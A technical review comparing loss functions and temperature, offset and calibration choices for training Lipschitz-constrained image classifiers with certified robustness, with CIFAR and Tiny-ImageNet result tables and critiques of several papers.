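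Singla and colleagues justify the term by arguing that cross-entropy stops enlarging margins once the loss is small, even if the network could still enlarge them. This argument holds when margins are large compared with the temperature. At t = 1/16 and a margin of 0.5, the two-class weight is 0.0003, and a constant push of 0.354 would be far larger.

Their loss uses t = 1, where the premise is doubtful. With ten classes and equal logits for the nine wrong ones, the weight on an example's gradient is still 0.85 at a margin of 0.5 and 0.55 at a margin of 2. Training at this temperature stalls because the examples' gradients cancel, so an extra term works mainly by changing which examples' gradients dominate.

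Raising the temperature also gives more relative weight to examples classified correctly by a large margin. But with two classes, no choice of t or u gives a correctly classified example more weight than a misclassified one. Certificate regularization with γ = 0.5 does, giving a weight of 0.73 at a margin of 0.5 and 0.62 at a margin of −0.5.

The second difference is that the reward pushes down only the highest-scoring rival, which determines the certificate, while cross-entropy pushes down every rival. At t = 1 with ten classes, a margin of 0.5 and nearly equal rivals, cross-entropy pushes each rival down with a strength of about 0.09. The reward adds 0.354 for the highest-scoring rival, so the total pressure on that class rises almost fivefold. A higher temperature would instead spread the pressure more evenly across the rivals.

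Cross-entropy with an offset and a low temperature comes closer. With u = √2 and t = 1/4, it also concentrates on the strongest rival and keeps increasing the margin when it is already 0.5, and it still gives weight to the misclassified examples. Singla and colleagues varied γ but not the temperature or the offset, so their experiments compare the reward with an untuned loss.

### Separating the reward from the new layers

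The same paper introduced two changes to the network. One is the Householder activation, which reflects a pair of values across a learned line when the pair falls on one side of it. This activation preserves gradient length and generalizes MaxMin, the usual activation in these networks, which sorts each pair.

The other change relaxes a constraint on the last layer. Earlier designs kept the rows of its weight matrix perpendicular and of length 1, so changing the row for one class forced changes in all the others. Singla and colleagues require only that each row have length 1. To get the certificate, they divide each gap between two logits by the distance between their rows.

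They trained eight convolutional networks of 5 to 40 layers for 200 epochs each and added the changes one at a time. The table shows the average change in accuracy over the eight networks, in percentage points. They left the relaxed last layer out of the main CIFAR-10 comparison because it made little difference with ten classes.

| Dataset | Change | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
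| CIFAR-10 | Householder activation | +0.9 | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Certificate regularization | −0.9 | +0.7 | +2.7 | +4.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Relaxed last layer | +3.1 | +3.8 | +3.3 | +2.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Householder activation | +1.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Certificate regularization | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.9 | +1.3 |

Both architectural changes raise clean accuracy and certified accuracy at every radius. Rewarding the margin slightly lowers clean accuracy and raises certified accuracy, mostly at the largest radius, as changes to the loss usually do.

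The paper's headline result combines the effects of the activation and the reward. For the 15-layer network on CIFAR-10, the paper reports a gain of 5.81 points at 108/255, with a drop of only 0.29 points in clean accuracy. The activation contributed 1.44 points of that gain and the reward 4.37. The activation also raised clean accuracy by 0.73 points, which offset most of the 1.02 points lost to the reward.

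To choose γ, Singla and colleagues trained the five-layer network with six values and measured accuracy on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images held out of training.

| γ | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.8 | 59.7 | 42.8 | 26.9 |
| 0.10 | 75.6 | 59.7 | 42.9 | 28.0 |
| 0.25 | 75.5 | 60.2 | 44.0 | 29.5 |
| 0.50 | 75.3 | 60.1 | 45.4 | 31.9 |
| 0.75 | 74.1 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 33.4 |
| 1.00 | 73.9 | 60.3 | 46.8 | 34.6 |

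Certified accuracy at 36/255 hardly changes with γ. At 108/255 it is still rising at γ = 1, but with a greater loss of clean accuracy. It gains 5.0 points over the first half of the γ range while clean accuracy falls by half a point, and 2.7 points over the second half while clean accuracy falls by 1.4.

They selected γ = 0.5. The paper also gives γ = 0.1 beside its results on both datasets, but the five-layer network's 5.0-point gain at 108/255 on the CIFAR-10 test set fits 0.5 in this table, not 0.1. If the CIFAR-100 runs did use 0.1, the smaller gains there may partly reflect a weaker reward.

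### The reward disappears from the follow-up

Singla and Feizi (2022) soon replaced the certificate regularization term in *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness*. They put a small network with one hidden layer in place of the last linear layer. The layers before it are 1-Lipschitz, so any radius certified around the features also holds around the image. They train on the worst perturbation of the features within a radius ρ and add a penalty, now multiplied by γ, on the small network's curvature to keep its certificates from becoming tiny.

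Training against the worst perturbation is close to using an offset. If the last layer were linear with perpendicular rows of length 1, the worst perturbation of size ρ would lower a two-class margin by exactly √2·ρ, as an offset u of that size would. The CIFAR-10 value, ρ = 36/255, corresponds to u = 0.20.

The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255 rose to 38.6%, which Singla and Feizi compare with 31.5% for their baseline. The baseline networks score about as well as the earlier paper's networks did without the reward. With the reward, the earlier paper had already reached 36.0%, and the gain over that result is 2.6 points instead of 7.1. The reward had contributed little at 36/255, so the new method's lead over the baseline there, 67.1% against 63.3%, would shrink less in the same comparison.

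### The capacity argument

In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz network can't give every example a large margin, so a loss should not keep rewarding large margins. Their argument uses the ramp loss, which is 1 for margins of zero or less and falls linearly to 0 at a margin of τ.

Every misclassified example has a ramp loss of 1, so the average ramp loss on new data is at least the error rate Pₑ. A standard bound limits how far the average on new data can exceed the average on n training examples. Combining the two gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

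average training ramp loss ≥ Pₑ − 2R − 3·√( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Here R is the network's Rademacher complexity, which measures its capacity to fit random labels. Lai and colleagues bound it by L/τ times the average length of the input vectors. A small Lipschitz constant therefore keeps R small, which raises the lower bound on the training loss.

This lower bound also limits how large the certificate reward can get. If τ is the largest margin in the training set, each example's ramp loss equals 1 − max(0, M)/τ, so minimizing the average ramp loss is the same as maximizing the average reward.

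The inequality shows the direction of L's effect, but it is too loose to show that the constraint is active for real images. A CIFAR-10 image with every value at 0.5 has a length of 27.7. With L = 1 and τ = 2, the limit on R is about 14, so the floor is near −27, and a ramp loss is never negative.

Other evidence supports the conclusion better. The limit on the combined radii of two images from different classes follows without a statistical argument. Lai and colleagues also plotted their networks' training margins and found none above 2.0, even when they raised γ.

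### Damping the large margins

If the total margin is limited, some of what the best-placed examples have could go to others. Logit annealing multiplies the general cross-entropy formula by a factor that shrinks as the true class becomes more probable:

loss = −t · (1 − p)^β · log p, where p is the true class's entry in softmax( (s − u·y)/t ).

The factor comes from focal loss, which was developed for object detection. The exponent β controls the strength of the factor, and β = 0 recovers the offset loss. Lai and colleagues use t = 0.75, u = 2 and β = 5, except in their LipConvNet experiments, where u = 2√2.

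Differentiating with respect to the true logit gives the gradient weight

w = (1 − p)^β · ( 1 − p − β·p·log p ).

The last term in the bracket is positive because log p is negative. It arises because raising p also lowers the loss by shrinking the factor. The weight can therefore exceed 1. With two classes and u = 2, it peaks at about 1.3 near a margin of −0.2, then drops steeply as the margin approaches u.

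The table compares the losses for two classes. The last column is the ratio of the weight at a margin of 2 to the weight at −0.5, which removes differences in overall scale that the learning rate could compensate for.

| Loss | M = −0.5 | M = 0.5 | M = 2 | Last ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy (t = 1, u = 0) | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Offset cross-entropy (t = 1/4, u = √2) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
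| Certificate regularization (t = 1, u = 0, γ = 0.5) | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Logit annealing (t = 0.75, u = 2, β = 5) | 1.30 | 1.14 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Logit annealing as used on LipConvNet (u = 2√2) | 1.18 | 1.31 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| The first annealing setting with β = 0 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Of these losses, plain cross-entropy most clearly favours the misclassified example over the one with a moderate margin. Offset cross-entropy weights those two almost equally and gives the third little weight. Certificate regularization favours examples that are already correct, especially those that have only just become correct, and it still gives an example whose radius is far beyond any usual target three quarters of the weight it gives the first example. Logit annealing with u = 2 weights the examples much as the offset loss does, but at three times the temperature.

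With the larger offset on LipConvNet, the damping starts at a higher margin. At a margin of 2, the highest Lai and colleagues observed, the weight is still 0.59, and the example with a margin of 0.5 now has more weight than the misclassified one.

Extra classes delay the damping further because they keep p low. With ten classes, rival classes with equal logits, and u = 2, the three weights are 1.08, 1.20 and 1.21, so the loss hardly damps any margin the network can reach. Real images usually have a few close rivals, so their weights lie between these values and those in the table.

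### Objections to certificate regularization

One of the three problems Lai and colleagues list with the reward is that the gradient jumps as an example crosses the decision boundary, as the formula above shows. They also plot the loss surface and find abrupt transitions where the term switches on or off, which they expect to make training unstable.

They call the next problem gradient domination. They plot the gradient of the reward against the true class's probability p, find that it goes to minus infinity as p approaches 1, and conclude that confident examples would outweigh the rest of the batch. The gradient diverges because it is taken with respect to p. With two classes and t = 1, the margin is log(p/(1 − p)), which changes ever faster with p near 1. The network's weights receive the gradient through the logits, where its size is a constant γ/√2.

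A weaker form of the objection still holds. At a margin of 2, the reward supplies most of the weight on an example (0.354 of 0.47), and its contribution does not depend on how large the margin already is. The distribution of certified radii on CIFAR-100 fits this. Adding the reward to cross-entropy raised the median radius from 0.258 to 0.275 and the variance by 37%. Logit annealing raised the median further, to 0.284, and the variance by only 9%.

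Their remaining complaint is that the reward increases the margin but lowers clean accuracy. Singla and colleagues found the same tradeoff in their CIFAR-10 ablation, but clean accuracy fell by only about one point.

### Logit annealing against the alternatives

The direct comparison uses a LipConvNet with ten convolutional layers, 32 initial channels and the block reflector layers that Lai and colleagues designed. Accuracies are in per cent. Lai and colleagues did not report results for certificate regularization on CIFAR-10.

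| Dataset | Loss | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 77.5 | 62.1 | 44.8 | 29.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit annealing | 76.9 | 63.4 | 47.2 | 32.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 48.5 | 34.1 | 22.6 | 14.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Certificate regularization | 48.4 | 34.7 | 23.6 | 15.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Logit annealing | 48.6 | 35.4 | 24.5 | 16.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Cross-entropy | 38.0 | 26.3 | 17.0 | 10.3 |
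| Tiny-ImageNet | Certificate regularization | 38.5 | 27.1 | 17.8 | 11.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Logit annealing | 39.4 | 28.1 | 18.2 | 11.6 |

On CIFAR-10, logit annealing and certificate regularization both trade some clean accuracy for certified accuracy. Annealing lowers clean accuracy by 0.6 points and raises certified accuracy at radius 108/255 by 3.4. In the ablation by Singla and colleagues, certificate regularization lowered the clean accuracy of a ten-layer network by 0.6 points and raised its certified accuracy by 4.3. The networks' layers differ, so these results do not rank the two losses, but they give no sign that annealing is better on this dataset.

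Logit annealing does better than certificate regularization on the datasets with more classes. Lai and colleagues compared the two losses in 16 pairs of networks, with three kinds of orthogonal layer and three widths. On average, annealing raised certified accuracy by about 0.6 points at radius 36/255 and 0.3 at 108/255. Clean accuracy was about the same on CIFAR-100 and 0.9 points higher with annealing on Tiny-ImageNet. The comparison favours annealing somewhat, because they chose its temperature, offset and exponent on CIFAR-100 with this type of network and report no similar search for the regularizer's γ.

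It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the annealing factor. Switching from the cross-entropy baseline to logit annealing also lowers the temperature and adds an offset, so three things change at once. The closest thing to a separate test of the factor is a sweep over β on CIFAR-100 with a ten-layer LipConvNet.

| β | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.6 | 35.5 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
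| 3 | 48.6 | 35.7 | 24.8 | 16.7 |
| 5 | 49.1 | 35.6 | 24.5 | 16.4 |
| 7 | 49.0 | 35.7 | 24.3 | 16.1 |

Stronger annealing lowers certified accuracy at 108/255 by about a point and may raise clean accuracy slightly, as expected from damping large margins. The other columns barely change. Even with β = 1, certified accuracy at 108/255 is higher than that of any ten-layer network trained with certificate regularization on CIFAR-100. Temperature and offset may therefore account for most of the advantage, but the sweep does not include the β = 0 run that would settle the question.

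Results on larger networks are consistent with this. Lai and colleagues trained BRONet, their main architecture, with logit annealing and EMMA, the offset that adapts to the runner-up class. Adding annealing to the medium-sized model on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy from 80.5% to 81.2% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 42.7% to 40.7%. If the model without annealing already used EMMA, as the network it builds on does, the new loss brought less additional benefit, and its damping of the margin was easier to see.

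On ImageNet, replacing only the loss in an existing Lipschitz network raised clean accuracy from 47.3% to 47.8% and certified accuracy at 108/255 from 16.9% to 18.7%. With 1,000 classes, the true class's probability stays low for longer, so the annealing factor probably removes little weight, and the offset and lower temperature probably account for more of the improvement.

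## Choosing the values: target radius, input scale and calibration

A temperature or offset copied from a paper can have a very different effect if the inputs are scaled differently, because a 1-Lipschitz network's margins depend on the units of its inputs. Two images that are 1 apart when pixel values run from 0 to 1 are 255 apart when they run from 0 to 255. A 1-Lipschitz network can then separate their logits by 255 times as much, so the same t acts on much larger margins.

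### Converting between input scales

If a network multiplies every image by c before its first 1-Lipschitz layer, its output can change by up to c times as much as the original image, so the network is c-Lipschitz with respect to that image. Because a Lipschitz constant and a temperature are interchangeable, settings t and u on the scaled inputs correspond to t/c and u/c on the original ones. The certified radius in original units is M/(√2·c).

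Many training pipelines subtract the average pixel value and divide by the standard deviation. The subtraction doesn't change the distance between two images, but dividing by a standard deviation of 0.25 multiplies it by 4, so c = 4.

| Input to the network | c | t = 1 is equivalent to, on [0,1] | Setting equivalent to t = 1/4 on [0,1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels in [0,1] | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Pixels in [0,1], divided by 0.25 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
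| Pixels in [0,1], divided by 0.20 | 5 | 1/5 | 5/4 |
| Pixels in [0,255] | 255 | 1/255 | 64 |

Plain cross-entropy on inputs divided by 0.25 therefore has the temperature that Prach and Lampert chose. On raw pixels in [0,255], it has a lower temperature than any used in the fixed-L experiments, where a temperature of 1/128 already left almost no test images certified.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, divide each colour channel by its standard deviation, which is about 0.20 for CIFAR-10 and about 0.225 for ImageNet. They do this in the model's first layer, so their radii refer to the original pixels. A Lipschitz network needs the same care, since a radius computed on standardized inputs would look about five times too large on CIFAR-10. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021)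 shows that an L-Lipschitz encoder is equivalent to a 1-Lipschitz one applied to L·x, and that this scaling does not improve the certificate.

Béthune and colleagues swept t from 1/8 to 4 with inputs in [0,1], but the settings for the CIFAR-10 trade-off curves in the same paper list an input scale of [0,256]. On that scale, the equivalent sweep would run from t = 32 to t = 1,024. One of the losses behind those curves has a hinge margin of 20, which is 0.078 on the [0,1] scale, well below the 0.20 that a certificate at 36/255 requires.

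The input scale may also affect how to interpret work on certificate regularization. In *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants*, Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023) list the maximum rate at which the gap between two class scores can change inside the loss, and note that input scaling affects it. This rate is √2, or about 1.41, for a 1-Lipschitz network with orthogonal last-layer rows, t = 1 and inputs in [0,1]. They list 5.6 for the CIFAR-10 LipConvNet of Singla and colleagues, about four times as much, which suggests that the inputs were divided by roughly 0.25.

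If so, the nominal t = 1 in those experiments was about 1/4 on the [0,1] scale. With ten classes and equal rivals, an example with a margin of 0.5 on that scale would have a gradient weight of 0.55, instead of the 0.85 it would have at t = 1. This would somewhat strengthen the argument that cross-entropy stops enlarging margins too early.

### Temperature and the learning rate

Changing t can also change the size of the training steps. Béthune and colleagues, whose loss has no balancing factor, compensate by halving the learning rate whenever they double τ. In their CIFAR-10 trade-off experiments, the learning rate ranged from 0.05 at the highest temperatures to 0.001 at the lowest.

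For ordinary gradient descent, this rule has the same effect as the balancing factor. But they used Adam, which divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. A constant factor in the loss then nearly cancels, so halving the learning rate makes the steps smaller instead of keeping them the same. Comparing temperatures under this rule therefore also means comparing step sizes, so it would be safer to tune the learning rate separately at each temperature.

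The input scale also affects optimization. Béthune and colleagues bound each layer's weight gradient by a quantity proportional to the length of the layer's input, but their bound on the bias gradient has no such factor. Larger inputs can therefore enlarge the weight gradients but not the bias gradients. When inputs are scaled by c, the biases must also be c times as large to have the same effect. Two settings that are equivalent after conversion have matching best functions, but training may reach them at different speeds.

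### Deriving the curve from a target radius

Losch and colleagues proposed setting the temperature and offset from a target radius ε and a probability p. They designed the method mainly for networks whose Lipschitz constant K is free to change during training, with a small penalty λK² to keep it from growing too far. For a classifier with a single output f, their calibrated Lipschitz-margin loss is

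log(1 + exp( (ε − y·f(x)/K) / σ )) + λK²,

where

σ = ε / log((1 − p)/p).

Dividing y·f(x) by K gives the certified radius, which is negative for a wrong prediction. The width σ is set so that the logistic curve, before the offset, equals p at a radius of −ε and 1 − p at +ε. The offset then moves the curve's midpoint to ε. For ε = 0.15 and p = 0.001, σ is 0.022.

For a 1-Lipschitz network with one output, this is the cross-entropy loss with u = ε and t = σ. Choosing p fixes the ratio u/t. A smaller p gives a lower temperature and a heavier penalty for examples that miss the target, so Losch and colleagues call p the slack.

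With several classes, their formula asks for a radius of 2ε. In a 1-Lipschitz network where the gap between two logits can change at a rate of √2, this means

u = 2√2·ε and t = √2·σ.

The offset is the same multiple of the radius that Prach and Lampert used in 2023.

The constants that Losch and colleagues list match their formula only if p is replaced by p/2. For example, at ε = 0.5 and p = 0.01, the printed formula gives 1/σ = 9.2, while using p/2 gives 10.6, the value they list. The substitution also explains how they could test p = 0.8, since the printed formula gives no positive width once p reaches 1/2. With p/2, the example corresponds to u = 1.41 and t = 0.13, which are the offset Prach and Lampert used in 2022 and about half their temperature.

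Dividing by K matters when K can change. Losch and colleagues also tried fixed temperatures in GloRo, an earlier margin loss for networks with a variable Lipschitz constant. The temperature did not affect the Lipschitz constant when the loss's scaling was included, and it had little or no effect on accuracy, because K changed to compensate. When the network's Lipschitz constant is fixed at L, dividing by it only changes the units.

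The table compares three CIFAR-10 networks trained with their original loss and with the calibrated one. CPL-XL and SLL-XL are large 1-Lipschitz networks, and SLL-XL originally used Prach and Lampert's loss. All values are percentages, and those for the calibrated loss are averages over nine runs.

| Network | Loss | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | GloRo | 77.4 | 59.6 | 40.8 | 24.8 |
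| Small convolutional network | Calibrated | 77.6 | 61.4 | 44.2 | 29.1 |
| CPL-XL | Original | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| CPL-XL | Calibrated | 78.8 | 65.9 | 51.6 | 38.1 |
| SLL-XL | Offset and temperature | 73.3 | 65.8 | 58.4 | 51.3 |
| SLL-XL | Calibrated | 73.0 | 65.5 | 57.8 | 51.0 |

On CIFAR-10, CPL-XL gains five points at 108/255 without losing clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100 the gain is larger, from 12.6% to 21.5%, at nearly the same clean accuracy. SLL-XL gains nothing on CIFAR-10 and at most 0.4 points on CIFAR-100. Losch and colleagues explain that SLL's original loss already has similar properties when the Lipschitz constant is fixed. The method's advantage on CPL-XL therefore probably comes from a better temperature and offset rather than from the formula used to derive them. Losch and colleagues also adjusted ε and p for each comparison to match or exceed the baseline's clean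 accuracy, so using the formula still requires tuning.

Two of their smaller experiments help separate the effect of the offset from that of the temperature. For the small CIFAR-10 network, they varied only the offset, keeping σ fixed. A larger offset sometimes raised certified accuracy at 36/255 but steadily lowered clean accuracy. The setting they highlight raised certified accuracy from 61.4% to 62.0% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.6% to 76.2%.

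On Tiny-ImageNet, a large change in the offset made almost no difference to accuracy. Moving from ε = 0.5 and p = 0.05 to ε = 0.75 and p = 0.005 raises the offset u, in the notation used here, by half, from 1.41 to 2.12, while t falls only from 0.19 to 0.18. Clean accuracy went from 37.1% to 37.5% and certified accuracy at 36/255 from 25.7% to 26.0%, while certified accuracy at 108/255 stayed at 12.0%.

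Changing the slack p had a stronger effect because it changes the temperature. As p rose from 0.01 to 0.8 on the small CIFAR-10 network, clean accuracy fell from 80% to 68%, and certified accuracy peaked at 61.9% at p = 0.4. The temperature therefore needs tuning even when the target radius is fixed.

### Changing the temperature during one run

Béthune and colleagues suggest that a single training run with a temperature schedule could replace a grid search over temperatures, because the final temperature seemed to determine where their Fashion-MNIST networks ended up on the trade-off curve.

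Such a run would start at one end of the range, change t slowly, and save the network at intervals. The designer would then measure clean and certified accuracy on held-out images and keep the saved network with the preferred balance between the two.

The schedule may not save computation. At the pace of the Fashion-MNIST runs, with 200 epochs at the starting temperature and 200 more for each factor of two, going from t = 4 to t = 1/16 would take 1,400 epochs, as many as seven separate 200-epoch runs. The schedule would still provide every temperature in between, but it would save time only if t could change faster, and some low-temperature networks already lagged behind the curve at this pace.

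Each run also covered only a factor of two, on an easy dataset. Agreement over such a small range does not show that the trained network will be independent of its starting point over a much larger one, so it would be sensible to check the chosen setting by retraining from scratch.

### Calibration as a selection rule

After a grid search or a schedule, someone still has to decide which point on the curve is best. Chiron and colleagues propose automating this choice by looking for the Lipschitz constant at which the network's confidence matches its accuracy.

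A classifier's confidence in a prediction is the softmax probability of the predicted class. The classifier is calibrated if, among all predictions with confidence 0.8, 80% are correct, and likewise for every other value. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. With predictions grouped into bins by confidence, it is the average absolute difference between a bin's mean confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

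Suppose a network makes 60 predictions with confidence 0.9, of which 80% are correct, and 40 with confidence 0.6, of which 65% are correct. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.10 in the first group and 0.05 in the second, so the calibration error is 0.6·0.10 + 0.4·0.05 = 0.08, or 8%.

In the fixed-L experiments on CIFAR-10, the network with L = 1 was underconfident, with an average confidence of 40% and an accuracy of 63%. At L = 128, the average confidence was 94% and the accuracy was 89%. Average confidence should equal accuracy at some value of L between 1 and 128.

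Temperature scaling measures the mismatch by dividing a trained network's logits by a single number T, set to the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out images. The network is overconfident if T is above 1 and underconfident if T is below 1. This T is separate from the training temperature t.

Chiron and colleagues' algorithm, LiST (Lipschitz Scaling Training), feeds T back into training:

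1. Set aside 10% of the training images, and start with L = 1.
2. Train for one epoch on the other 90% at the current L.
3. Find the best T on the images set aside.
4. Replace L with L/T, spreading the change equally over the network's layers.
5. Repeat from step 2 until L varies by less than 0.1% over 30 epochs.
6. Freeze L, return the held-out images to the training set, and train for another 100 epochs.

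If L is 40 and T is 1.1, the next L is 36.4. Equivalently, the rule multiplies the training temperature t by T after every epoch.

L has to be adjusted during training rather than once at the end, because a network trained at a different L learns a different function with a different accuracy. Early in training the predictions are uncertain, so T is below 1 and L rises quickly. Once the network starts to fit the images, it becomes overconfident and L slowly falls. On CIFAR-10, runs that started with L between 0.01 and 10 ended within 3% of one another.

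Chiron and colleagues train until L itself settles, which takes about 2,200 epochs. In a slide presentation of the method, they report that the networks are calibrated regardless of training duration, so calibration alone does not show when to stop. Validation loss is also a poor guide, since it can level off or rise slightly while robustness is still improving.

### Results and limits of LiST

The table compares LiST with two of the fixed-L networks on CIFAR-10. All accuracies and errors are in per cent, averaged over three runs.

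| Training | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | AutoAttack at 0.5 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed L = 32 | 86.7 | 30.8 | 41.9 | 1.60 |
| LiST, no offset | 86.6 | 34.5 | 43.3 | 0.79 |
| Fixed L = 4 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 51.8 | 13.46 |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.9 | 63.1 | 53.0 | 1.17 |

Without an offset, LiST settles near L = 34.7, or t = 1/34.7. Its clean accuracy is nearly the same as that of the network with fixed L = 32, and its certified accuracy is almost four points higher. That advantage is doubtful, because the paper's ablation table gives only 25.8% certified accuracy for LiST at the same L and almost the same clean accuracy. The standard deviation of 1.8 points in the main results is too small to account for this discrepancy, and the paper does not explain it.

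With an offset of 3, LiST reaches nearly the same accuracies as the network with fixed L = 4. Its calibration error is much lower, but Chiron and colleagues evaluated the fixed-L networks without temperature scaling. Temperature scaling would probably remove most of the L = 4 network's 13.46% calibration error, and it would not change the network's clean or certified accuracy. The comparison shows that LiST produces calibrated networks directly, but it does not show a clearly better trade-off.

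The offset moves LiST along the curve indirectly. Training with the offset widens the margins, but the calibration step uses the logits without it. Those logits then look overconfident, so T rises above 1 and L falls. Because LiST adds the offset to logits that scale with L, the target radius is 3/(√2·L), which changes during training. At L = 34.7 the target would be only 0.06, and it would reach 36/255 only if L fell to about 15. An offset of 3 in LiST therefore cannot be compared directly with an offset of 3 in a 1-Lipschitz network.

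Calibration makes the predicted probabilities trustworthy but doesn't require robustness at any radius, so a calibrated network may be less robust than a user wants. On CIFAR-10, LiST without an offset certified 34.5% of the test images at 36/255, far below the 62.1% of the network with L = 4. On CIFAR-100, it reached 57.3% clean accuracy but only 10.4% certified accuracy at that radius, while the ten-layer LipConvNet that Lai and colleagues trained with logit annealing reached 48.6% and 35.4%. The architectures differ, but someone who needs certificates would clearly prefer the LipConvNet's results.

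Chiron and colleagues prove that a calibrated L exists if T changes continuously with L and is below 1 at a small L and above 1 at a large one, because T must then equal 1 somewhere in between. Continuity is a strong assumption, since a small change in L could lead training to a different solution. The paper does not prove that there is only one such L, although this would follow if T always increased with L. The proof also does not guarantee that the update rule converges. The evidence for convergence is that runs with different starting values agree.

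The value found on one task does not transfer to another. LiST settled at 25.0 on CIFAR-100 and 14.7 on Tiny-ImageNet, and Chiron and colleagues note that the value also depends on the architecture, data augmentation and optimizer. It depends on the input scale too, because multiplying the inputs by 4 would divide the equivalent L by 4.

Returning the held-out images to the training set helps only a little. On Tiny-ImageNet, it raised clean accuracy by 0.5 points and certified accuracy by 0.6, and the gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller. Chiron and colleagues argue that this step cannot harm generalization because the extra images tighten a theoretical upper bound on the error. With 10% of the data held out, the bound shrinks by about 5%, but the actual error could still rise.

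LiST replaces the search over L, but the user still has to choose the offset, and each new offset needs another full run of about 15 hours on one graphics card. If the required radius is known, comparing settings by certified accuracy at that radius on held-out images is more direct, and it requires running each trained network only once on those images. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) also describes selection on held-out data, with a target Lipschitz constant chosen on part of the official training set and kept fixed for all later tests.

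## Conclusions about Lipschitz networks that came from untuned losses

Increasing L from 1 to 128, equivalent to lowering the temperature from 1 to 1/128, raised the clean accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network by 25 points. An experiment at a single setting is therefore weak evidence about what an architecture can do. Even so, researchers have concluded from such experiments that Lipschitz networks are too inexpressive for hard tasks, that cross-entropy does not suit them, and that one Lipschitz architecture is better than another.

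### What the expressiveness claim rests on

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) wrote in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* that Lipschitz-based approaches "suffer from some representational limitations". Béthune and colleagues quote this as an example of a common belief, but the 2018 paper's proofs support a narrower claim.

The first of those proofs supports Lipschitz networks. If training examples of opposite classes are always more than c apart, some function with Lipschitz constant 2/c classifies them all correctly and is robust within a radius of c/2. In CIFAR-10, 95% of the images are at least 4.58 away from the nearest image of another class, so a radius of 2.29 is possible for those images, more than five times the largest one usually tested. Huster and colleagues add that such a function may be hard to learn and may generalize poorly.

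The limitation they prove comes from bounding the Lipschitz constant by multiplying the norms of the layers. They measure a perturbation by the largest change to any single input value (the ℓ∞ norm), for which the norm of a weight matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values. If k is the product of these norms, a ReLU network with one input and one output satisfies

total change in slope + |slope at the far left| + |slope at the far right| ≤ 2k.

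For the function |x|, the left-hand side is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so k must be at least 2 even though its Lipschitz constant is 1. A sine wave keeps changing slope forever, so no finite k is enough to approximate it everywhere with arbitrarily small error.

Huster and colleagues extend the limit to Euclidean distance in one sentence, arguing that a matrix's largest singular value never exceeds its largest row sum. This is false in general. For example, a 2×1 matrix whose entries are both 1 has row sums of 1 but a largest singular value of √2.

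A similar limit does hold for Euclidean distance, and the proof is short for one hidden layer. Far to the right, only hidden units with positive input weights are active, and far to the left, only those with negative ones. Each unit therefore contributes to the slope at one end only. If K is the product of the two layers' norms, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|slope at the far left| + |slope at the far right| ≤ K,

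so |x| again needs a bound of 2.

If both weight matrices have norm 1, a ReLU network with one hidden layer can represent |x|/2 but not |x|. If the task is to separate the points between −1 and 1 from those outside, |x| − 1 and (|x| − 1)/2 classify every point the same way. At x = 3, a distance of 2 from the boundary, the certified radius is 2 for the first function and 1 for the second. The constraint therefore halves the certified radius without reducing accuracy, and no choice of temperature or offset can restore the larger radius.

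A 1-Lipschitz network can represent |x| if it uses the MaxMin activation. The first layer maps x to (x/√2, −x/√2), MaxMin sorts this pair into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and a last layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 turns the result into |x|. Both layers' weight vectors have length 1. According to *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), the finding by Huster and colleagues inspired GroupSort, the family of sorting activations that includes MaxMin. Most later 1-Lipschitz networks use an activation of this kind, so the |x| example does not apply to them.

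Huster and colleagues also trained a network with 500 hidden units on MNIST and penalized the product of its layer norms. A stronger penalty enlarged the certified region at first, but beyond some point it only reduced accuracy. The same happened on the training images, and adding layers helped little. They concluded that these networks underfit and need more expressive power.

An untuned temperature does not fully explain this result. A stronger penalty lowers the Lipschitz constant, which has the same effect as raising the temperature, so varying the penalty was already a kind of temperature sweep. But it did not replace a search over offsets, which might have enlarged the certified region further.

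### The claim that cross-entropy is unsuitable

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (February 2022) blame the loss instead of the architecture in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, a set of slides for DEEL, a French and Canadian research project. On one slide, they say cross-entropy is "not suitable for 1-Lipschitz networks" and propose a loss based on optimal transport. They compare the two losses using adversarial images of handwritten digits, which illustrate a difference but do not measure accuracy or certificates.

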